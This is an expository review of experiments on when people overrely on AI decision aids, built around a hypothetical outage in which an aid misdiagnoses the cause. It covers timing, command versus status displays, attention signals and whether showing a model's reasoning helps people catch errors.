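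Anchoring could help explain why earlier experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer, and having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. The hotel-review experiment fits this explanation less well, because its participants also decided first and some still relied on the AI under time pressure. That may be because people who are almost guessing have little reason to stay with their first answer.

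### Deciding first under a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues directly tested whether the AI's recommendation should come before or after a person's own answer. Their 316 online participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines for as many sick aliens as they could, using a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules for each alien. One group saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth received a random mix of the three arrangements.

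Half of the participants had a timer that recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation then got 20 more seconds to reconsider. They could go over the time, but the timer's numbers turned orange and then red. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one (worth half a point) 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when it had not recommended the best medicine.

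| | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI first | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Timer, AI first | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |
| Timer, no AI | – | 44 | 0.51 |

Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. With a timer, those who saw it first overrelied on it considerably more, but they were also 14 seconds faster. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and both groups did far better than people who had no AI.

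The scores were so close because reducing overreliance could add only a few points. In 100 puzzles, the AI gives a wrong or inferior recommendation about 40 times, so reducing overreliance by 15 percentage points means following six fewer of these. Someone who rejects a bad recommendation may still fail to find the best medicine, and rejecting an inferior one gains half a point at most. The extra 14 seconds per puzzle add up to 23 minutes, or almost four minutes for each bad recommendation avoided. That is a long time in a puzzle but could be worth spending in an outage, where following a wrong verdict may waste an hour.

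An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that hurrying can become a habit. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on an AI that answered first was 56% with timers and 51% without, not a significant difference. People who had worked under a timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Engineers who often deal with urgent outages might likewise rush through a minor fault even when they have plenty of time.

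Answering first helped some people more than others. People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues compared participants who had a timer and a mix of arrangements. Those who overrelied more than average scored 55% on hard puzzles when the AI came first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the AI first. This suggests asking for a first answer only from people who tend to overrely, and only on hard problems.

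It would be difficult to identify those engineers. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly, so the aid would have to learn from each engineer's past decisions. If the aid is right 98% of the time, an engineer who handles 50 incidents a year will see about one wrong verdict a year, which is too little evidence to judge anyone by. Adapting the aid to the incident is more practical. For example, it could ask for a first guess only when the team has not seen the alarm before.

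Showing the AI's answer first only some of the time may increase overreliance. Without a timer, participants who sometimes saw the AI's answers first overrelied on those answers more than participants who always saw them first. This did not happen with a timer, possibly because overreliance was already high.

The puzzles favoured careful thinking more than an outage does. All the information was on the screen, the explanation was easy to verify, and nobody had habits to fall back on. During an outage, an engineer has to find the relevant graph first, and may have seen fifty similar alarms that a deployment had caused.

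### When the problem takes longer to work out

For longer problems, the best time to consult an AI depends on the total time available. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 online participants to act as city councillors and decide on a settlement offered by a company that had polluted the local water. Participants read seven documents of mixed reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot with access to all the documents. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors, made-up claims and repetition.

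| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal was statistically significant overall, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not. The evidence that early access helps under time pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm when people have more time.

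People who started with the chatbot seem to have done less of their own thinking. With 30 minutes instead of 10, those who first worked alone came up with about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those who had it from the start gained almost none. People who could use it throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. An early verdict may similarly leave engineers with a poorer understanding of the system if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

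The timing results apply only loosely to wrong diagnoses. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so they measured what people gain or lose by consulting a reliable source. Their participants also wrote essays, which benefit from a wide range of arguments, whereas engineers handling an outage usually need to find one correct cause. But the scores show a risk in holding back the verdict. People who got the chatbot only for about the last three minutes of a 10-minute task had the lowest average score of any group, and 38% of them said they couldn't make good use of it.

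Late access was more useful when people had time to act on it. With 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Some had argued only against the settlement until the chatbot gave them reasons in favour. Working alone first would suit the review that many teams hold after an incident. The next day, with no customers waiting, engineers could write down their own account of the cause and then compare it with the aid's.

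### Questions that come after the verdict

An aid can also show its verdict first and then require the engineer to answer a question before acting on it. Ghosh and colleagues compared two such questions in an experiment with 214 participants, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

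Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question. That difference was significant, but neither question differed significantly from the plain button. Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful, so a designer who asks engineers which prompt they prefer could choose the wrong one.

The results on accuracy are harder to interpret because the raw data and the statistical model conflict. In the raw data, people who answered the question about assumptions judged the AI's work most accurately. In the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were less accurate than those with the plain button. The model also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, whereas they did worse on them in the raw data. If right and wrong answers were swapped in the model, that would explain both reversals, but this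 is only a guess. Until the conflict is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence on either question.

Forcing methods can also fail for professional-style judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

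A question about assumptions does at least seem to suit a diagnosis. The message about the 02:25 deployment depends on the assumption that the new code changed how checkout uses its database connections. An engineer who has to name that assumption may remember that the release only changed the wording on a button. By contrast, a question about what would happen if the rollback failed directs attention to the remedy, and the engineer could answer it well without doubting the cause.

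### What a first guess is worth

Whether to ask for a first guess depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that following a wrong verdict wastes 60 minutes, and that guessing first makes engineers 15 percentage points less likely to follow one, as in the timed alien puzzles. If the aid is right 90% of the time, guessing first saves an average of 0.1 × 0.15 × 60, or 0.9 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the guess takes less than 54 seconds. That limit is 11 seconds for routine incidents where the aid is right 98% of the time, and four and a half minutes for an unfamiliar alarm where it is right half the time.

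These figures are optimistic, because they assume that everyone who rejects a wrong verdict avoids losing the whole hour. They also ignore the risk that engineers will cling to a wrong guess, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Suppose guessing first leads engineers to reject an extra five in every 100 right verdicts, and each rejection leads to 20 minutes of needless searching. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, this adds an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 minutes per verdict, which cancels the entire benefit. With the unfamiliar alarm, it adds only half a minute, which still leaves a benefit of four minutes.

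A quick guess may also help less than these figures suggest. The people in the puzzle experiment had worked out a full answer before they saw the AI's, which probably let them recognise a bad recommendation. An engineer can type a suspected cause in ten seconds, but a guess based on the alarm alone contains little information. It may still be useful if it makes the engineer think of a second possible cause to compare with the AI's verdict.

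The best time to ask engineers for their own suspicion is while the aid is still working. Kiro's agent took thirteen and a half minutes to post its diagnosis, and an engineer who is already awake can use such a wait to look around and write down a suspicion without delaying anything. If the aid answers within seconds, the case for showing the verdict first is stronger, at least for familiar alarms. Showing the verdict only on request is harder to recommend. Swaroop and colleagues leave open how this performs under a deadline, and an engineer with three alarms will probably request the verdict at once and so still see it first.

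At 02:40, the aid should ask the engineer what they think the cause is while it searches the logs, then post its verdict even if they haven't replied. An engineer who had already typed "slow database?" would have a reason to check the storage graph before rolling back the deployment.

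## Naming a cause or telling the engineer what to do

The 02:40 message names a cause ("The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool") and tells the engineer what to do ("Roll it back"). An aid could post either statement alone. A designer who wants the shortest message might keep only the instruction, since the engineer acts on it, while a more cautious designer might keep only the cause and let the engineer choose the remedy.

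### Four stages of work

Researchers usually describe this choice with a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It divides the handling of a problem into four stages, and automation can take over any of them. A short message can stop at each stage:

| Stage | Message at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Checkout errors since 02:38. Connection pool full. Last deployment 02:25. |
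| Analysing it | The 02:25 deployment has exhausted the database connection pool. |
| Choosing an action | Roll back the 02:25 deployment. |
| Carrying it out | Ready to roll back the 02:25 deployment. Confirm? |

The degree of automation rises when an aid goes on to a later stage or does more within one. An aid that helps choose an action does more if it gives only the best remedy than if it lists every possible one. Similarly, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that an alarm that identifies a specific problem does more analysis than a master alarm that only signals trouble.

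A message that stops before naming a cause can still suggest one. The first message in the table contains only facts, but the aid selected them and left out the slow storage node. Many engineers who read those three facts would blame the deployment.

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help more when the aid is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to taller trees falling harder. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found this pattern, but few of the experiments involved working operators on realistic equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-off.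 Defenders of the trade-off replied that the simulation and its measures could not support so strong a conclusion. The question remains unsettled for control rooms, and the most direct evidence on naming a cause or telling people what to do comes from pilots and students.

### Pilots with ice on the wings or the tail

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two kinds of message in a flight simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back) can cause a stall, which is a loss of lift. The two stalls require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes the stall worse. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps.

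*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a project paper that Sarter co-wrote, describes the set-up. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display, which recommended a response. Both displays were right 70% of the time. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would, so the pilots could feel evidence that a display was wrong.

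Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information, and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when it came as a command, and also when the pilot did not know the type of icing well.

By a rough calculation, stall rates of 18% with correct messages and 89% with wrong ones average out to about 39% at 70% accuracy, which is worse than having no aid. The displays would have had to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid.

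The command display may have done more harm because it let pilots start responding without first recalling what to do. A pilot who reads only "tailplane ice" has to recall the response, and may notice in that moment that the shaking feels wrong for that diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe the command display as showing a diagnosis with a recommendation added, while Bragg and colleagues mention only the response. If the pilots saw no diagnosis, they also had less to compare with what they felt.

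Checking was hard in either case. Bragg and colleagues also report a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot can't see the tailplane from the cockpit.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that gave progressively more help with the decision. According to Manzey and colleagues, every aid improved performance when it was right and reduced accuracy below the unaided level when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most with the aid that recommended a single best choice.

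### Students with three versions of the same aid

Experiments with the spacecraft simulator from the earlier sections produced a different result. In their first experiment with it, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that named the cause of each fault, and the third had one that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student confirmed.

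After training and a test similar to those described earlier, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. They worked without the aid in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a nineteenth, with no sign that anything had changed. The experimenters had again warned the students to check every diagnosis.

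| What the aid did | Correct diagnoses while the aid was right | Average time to the right repair order | Wrong diagnosis of the last fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the cause | about 100% | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Also listed actions | about 100% | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Also carried them out | about 100% | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| No aid | about 91% | longer | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

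While the aids were right, students using them diagnosed nearly every fault, worked faster and reported a lower workload. But 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without one, 13 found the real fault, so most of those 18 could probably have found it without the aid.

The three aided groups did not differ significantly in how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the group with the most automation made the fewest errors. The degree of automation may still matter, because the groups were so small that the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Even five errors in one group and eleven in another would have fallen just short of statistical significance on a standard test.

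It did find a difference in how students checked. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91.1% for the hardest faults, where they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. Most of this drop came from the students whose aid carried out the repairs, who generally looked at the readings but skipped the interventions. An engineer with a one-click rollback might similarly open the graphs but not send a test query to the database.

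In the last block, when students worked without the aid, all three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start. But students who had used the most automated aid, which carried out the repairs, were no better at keeping the oxygen level steady by hand, while the other two groups had improved considerably. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) likewise found that people gained most when automation carried out the actions but recovered less well when it failed.

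### Looking but not seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped any of the readings needed to tell that it was wrong. The other 11 had opened them all. These readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had shown they knew how to interpret them.

According to the mouse records, while the aid was right, students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as students who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, apparently because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students, too, had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

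Viewing times alone can't rule out that some students understood the readings and quickly dismissed them. The follow-up experiment with 88 students, described earlier, makes that unlikely for most of them. Experienced people make the same mistake. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which airline pilots misjudged what their flight computer was doing even after looking at the indicator that showed it.

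This undermines the idea that an aid is safe as long as the engineer has access to the evidence. Eleven of the 42 students opened everything they needed and still missed the error. At most 24 others opened everything and caught it, so a complete check failed at least 31% of the time (11 of 35). In the earlier rule for when a check is worth its time, d was the chance that the check exposes a wrong verdict. Here d was at most 0.69, even though the evidence took only a few clicks to open and was perfectly clear, which graphs from a real outage seldom are.

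A link to the storage graph under the 02:40 message would therefore let the engineer check the verdict, but wouldn't by itself make the check effective. Looking at the graph is more likely to help an engineer who already knows what it would show if the verdict were wrong.

### Why orders hurt the pilots more

The results most likely differ because the two experiments left people different amounts to decide after learning the cause. In the spacecraft experiment, each diagnosis led directly to a repair that the student picked from a menu. The listed actions were mostly about keeping the system stable during the repair, after the student had already accepted or rejected the diagnosis. A pilot who knew where the ice was still had to decide how to move the controls, unless the command display showed which movement to make.

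Time probably mattered too. The students took 20 to 30 seconds over a diagnosis and could have taken longer, but a pilot close to a stall has to move the controls almost immediately. The pilots' displays were also wrong often enough for them to learn caution, which may have helped those who still had to choose the response themselves. The students had no such experience to make them cautious. No experiment has separated these explanations, and with such small groups, chance is also a possible explanation.

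If the first explanation is right, deleting "Roll it back" from the 02:40 message would achieve little, because anyone who blames a deployment already knows to roll it back. Deleting the instruction would matter more if the message were "The main database is failing. Switch to the standby." A failing database might instead need a restart, a repair or less traffic, so an engineer choosing a remedy would have a reason to look at the database more closely.

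An aid can act on its own and still leave time for someone to check it. In an earlier experiment with a similar simulator, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested an aid that carried out its plan unless the student vetoed it within a fixed time. Students with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than students whose aid only recommended actions, and they coped better when it failed completely. Manzey and colleagues point out that the fixed interval also put the two groups under different amounts of time pressure, which confounds the comparison. Students with the veto aid could not speed up a repair by confirming it, so they had nothing to gain from skipping the check. A one-minute countdown before an automatic rollback might work in the same way, if the engineer is awake and watching.

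### A wrong verdict against no verdict

An aid that is unsure can also give no diagnosis. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of missing and wrong diagnoses in another process-control simulation. After several trials in which the aid was always right, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. People who received no diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much more among those who received a wrong one.

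The comparison gives designers a reason to let an aid withhold a diagnosis that it has little support for, or at least mark it as doubtful, as Wickens and colleagues recommend. Withholding a diagnosis also has a drawback, because the engineer must then search alone and may no longer be used to doing so. But an engineer who knows there is no diagnosis will at least start searching, whereas the wrong diagnosis at 02:40 stopped the search.

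### Saying where to look

An aid can direct attention without recommending an action. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared attention signals, which only flag a decision as important, with action signals, which state what to do. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games in which an AI showed them the best move at critical moments, only flagged those moments, or gave no help.

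Players made better moves with either signal than without one, and the action signal, which showed the best move, helped more on the move where it appeared. But on the moves that followed, players who had seen the best move made more mistakes and took longer. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to a loss of effort and concentration. Another possible cause is that a strong engine's move leads to positions the player would not have chosen and does not understand. Players who had received only a flag thought for longer and played better afterwards.

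Either explanation would apply to an outage. An engineer who rolls back on an AI's instruction and sees the errors return ten minutes later has to plan the next step without having thought through the first. This can happen even when the advice is right, since a correct repair may be only the first of several needed.

The chess result isn't evidence about overreliance, because the AI's moves were reliably excellent. Its attention signal would also add less in an outage, where the engineer already knows from the alarm that the moment is critical. To be useful, the signal would have to include where to look, and then it could be wrong. The signal "Check the 02:25 deployment" would send the engineer to the wrong place, though the engineer would be less convinced than if the AI had named a cause.

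How much a flag helps depends on experience. An attention signal alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of an action signal, but gave weaker players less. A senior engineer may need only "storage and deployments both changed before the failure", but that message would leave a new colleague stuck.

### Recommendations that arrive late

Recommendations did little harm in an experiment with medical professionals, probably because most participants had already made up their minds. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 doctors and other clinicians to judge whether badly injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants heard 12 case reports of about 90 seconds each and had 30 more seconds to finish answering. For some cases they had no aid. For others, a display summarised the findings as they came in.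 For the rest, the display also showed risk estimates and a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no aid. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a statistically significant increase. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment shows that the full display helps, but not that the recommendation is the reason.

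Clinicians were also selective about when they changed their answers. They switched in 15 of the 66 decisions (23%) in which they had chosen a wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared. When they had chosen the right answer and a wrong recommendation appeared, they abandoned their answer in two of 31 decisions (6%). By the before-and-after method, relative AI reliance was low and relative self-reliance very high. The numbers are small, and in about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared.

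Some clinicians used the recommendation as a second opinion. One emergency physician wrote that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. Others ignored the recommendations completely, and several worried about the legal consequences of overruling one. A plant operator whose control system records each rejected recommendation might well worry about the same thing.

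The pilots got the icing displays' advice while they still had to work out what was happening, whereas the clinicians had usually answered before they got any advice. An order may therefore do less harm if the engineer already suspects something else when it arrives. That fits the earlier finding that people under a deadline overrelied less when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. But an order that arrives late also corrects few mistakes. The clinicians kept 51 of those 66 wrong answers.

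### When an order is the better message

A command is better when a delay would do more harm than an occasional wrong action. Bragg and colleagues recommend commands for problems such as a stall, where the pilot must respond immediately. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. Poulidis and colleagues add that, if the advice is reliable, action signals suit people who are too busy or exhausted to think a problem through. An on-call engineer at 02:40 may be both too busy and too exhausted to do so.

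For an outage, the choice can be put into numbers. Let s be the minutes an order saves when the verdict is right, because the engineer doesn't have to work out the remedy. Let x be the additional share of wrong verdicts that engineers follow because of the order. As before, p is the chance that the verdict is right and L is the time lost by acting on a wrong one. Adding the order saves time on average when:

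*p × s > (1 − p) × x × L*

Nobody has measured x for engineers. If it were 15 percentage points, with p = 0.9 and L = 60 minutes, an order would be worth adding if it saved more than one minute. "Roll it back" saves a few seconds at most, because the remedy is obvious from the cause. An order to switch to a standby database, with a link to a procedure the engineer has never used, could save ten minutes. But if a mistaken switch would lose data and take a day to undo, the order would have to save more than 24 minutes.

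Some instructions are safer because they don't depend on the diagnosis. In the 02:40 incident, pausing non-urgent jobs that use the same database would ease the shortage of connections whether newly deployed code or slow storage had caused it. The aid could recommend that step immediately and name the deployment only as a possible cause. Customers might be able to pay again sooner, and the engineer would still have a reason to look for the cause.

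## Showing or hiding the model's reasoning

Designers also have to decide whether a message that names a cause or an action should include the model's reasoning. The reasoning could help an engineer spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Since 2025, several research groups have tested which effect is stronger by giving people a language model's answer with or without its reasoning.

### Traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations

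Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of these traces, not the traces themselves. For an after-the-fact explanation, a model receives the finished answer and writes an argument for it. This may be a different model from the one that answered.

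For the invented incident, the texts might look like this:

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Errors start at 02:38. Traffic is normal. Pool is full. Could storage be slow? Possible, but there was a deployment at 02:25, and that fits the timing better. New code may not be releasing connections. So the deployment. |
| Summary of the trace | I compared traffic with recent changes and found that the 02:25 deployment best fits the timing. |
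| After-the-fact explanation | The 02:25 deployment is the cause because new code can fail to release connections, and the pool was full 13 minutes later. |

Only the trace mentions storage, so an engineer who read that far might open the storage graph. The other two texts give no hint of another possible cause.

None of these texts has to be faithful, which is researchers' term for a text that records how the model reached its verdict, though it is natural to read them that way. Developers have models write traces because this improves the answers, and a trace can improve an answer without documenting the computation behind it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can diverge from the internal computations that produce its answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers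 after intermediate text that meant nothing to a reader, and add that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. A summary can lose more information, and a model that writes an explanation for a given answer can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to an engineer, who can check a claim such as "the new code fails to release connections" by reading the code, whether or not that claim influenced the verdict. But the engineer can't conclude from the trace that the aid ruled out slow storage. A log of the aid's queries would be better evidence of that, because ordinary software records them as they happen.

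### Ten logic problems and an AI that solved five

Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 online participants to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once on every problem before choosing an answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten. One group saw only the chatbot's answer. Another saw its full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

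| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average length of session | 43 minutes | 51 minutes | 59 minutes |

People with the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. All three groups thought they had solved about eight, so the full-trace group overestimated itself the most. No format helped people tell which of their answers were right. In every group, they were only about five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

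Something other than the trace may have lowered the scores. The other two groups' chatbot ran on GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available, so the full-trace group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models may still differ in style and in the kinds of mistakes they make. The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the trace look better than it is. But it also let people answer without ever seeing the model's answer, and someone who looked for that answer in a long trace could have misread it.

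Neither problem affects the comparison between the answer alone and the summary, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. The summary significantly raised trust but didn't change the score, so an evaluator who relied on a trust questionnaire would have chosen a format that didn't improve performance. A statistical analysis linked the overestimates more to how interesting and enjoyable people found the interaction than to trust. The researchers measured all of this after the task, so they can't be sure what caused what.

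Participants reported using the same text in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% described the model as their main source of answers, and one of them "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% said they first worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, 28% relied mainly on the model and 29% worked out their own answer first. Several people in the full-trace group found the traces too long, and one asked the chatbot to shorten them.

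Someone who copied every answer would have scored five, so all three groups must have rejected some of the wrong answers. But as explained earlier, a total score can't distinguish overreliance from underreliance.

### Judging answers that one can't check

Palod and colleagues counted right and wrong AI answers separately. Their participants had a secondary-school education and judged AI answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, a full trace, a summary, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

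The last two columns below apply the earlier formulas for discrimination (d′) and for the acceptance threshold (c) to the published percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
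| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. With a full trace, people accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as they did with two-sided arguments. Even the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. The two-sided arguments differed in that people accepted fewer wrong answers without becoming more willing to accept answers in general.

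The experiment is also too small to rank the formats. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. Participants accepted about seven fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments than with the bare answer, a difference that could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The increase in acceptance of right answers with a full trace, about 15 in 100, is better supported.

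Prior knowledge, which participants rated for each problem before seeing the AI's answer, seemed to matter. When they said they might solve the problem given more time, which is roughly an engineer's position at 02:40, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the bare answer, 62% with a full trace and 64% with two-sided arguments. When they said they already knew the answer, they did best with the bare answer (80%) and worst with two-sided arguments (62%). These subgroups are even smaller samples, but it makes sense that someone who knows the cause gains little from a debate about it.

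People were poor judges of which text reflected the model's reasoning. A different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, yet in 83% of cases people said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full trace.

Still, traces that people disliked may have served as a warning. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A confused or sloppy trace may therefore have given them a clue about the answer that a polished explanation written afterwards would have hidden.

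### Arguing both sides of the deployment

At 02:40, a two-sided message might add these lines to the verdict: "For: the pool filled 13 minutes after the deployment. Against: the release changed no database code, and queries are taking longer than usual." The second line gives the engineer a reason to doubt the verdict and somewhere else to look.

The benefit of two-sided arguments depends on what the aid has found. If it never checked query times, it might write only that other causes are possible, which is true of every outage. It would also have to argue against right verdicts, and a good argument could lead an engineer to reject a rollback that would have worked. In the exam experiment, people accepted slightly more right answers with two-sided arguments than with none, but they had initially rejected 40% of the right answers. Engineers who use a reliable aid would probably start by rejecting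 far fewer, so there would be more right verdicts that a counterargument could lead them to reject.

Suppose the acceptance rates in the table held for engineers, with the earlier figures of 60 minutes lost by following a wrong verdict and 20 by rejecting a right one. If the aid were right 90% of the time, engineers would lose an average of 10.4 minutes per incident with a bare verdict, 8.6 with two-sided arguments and 7.7 with a full trace. Two-sided arguments would do better than a full trace if the aid were right less than about 75% of the time. These figures leave out reading time, and spending three minutes reading a full trace would cancel its advantage over the bare verdict. Arguing both sides therefore suits unfamiliar alarms better than routine ones, as does asking for a first guess.

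### More agreement but little gain in accuracy

Other experiments show more clearly that explanations can act as persuasion. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI labelled each example as effective or not and was right 80% of the time. In some rounds the label came alone, and in others it came with a written reason, highlighted words, or both.

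| | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 |
| Tutors, with written reason | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| Others, label only | 75.5% | 13.4% | 6.9 |
| Others, with written reason | 79.7% | 11.5% | 11.9 |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but neither they nor the highlighting significantly affected accuracy. By the earlier formula, d′ fell slightly, from about 0.41 to 0.34 among tutors and from 0.42 to 0.37 among the others. The written reasons thus made people more likely to accept the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error, though it also took people longer.

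The first column overstates the AI's influence, because people working alone also misjudged about half of the examples that the AI got wrong. Seeing only the AI's label raised tutors' error rate on these examples from 52% to 66%, and adding the written reason raised it by another nine points.

Expertise protected the tutors only to a limited extent. When they saw only a label, the tutors followed fewer wrong labels than the other participants, but they also rejected more correct ones and were less accurate overall. When the label came with a written reason, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either type of error.

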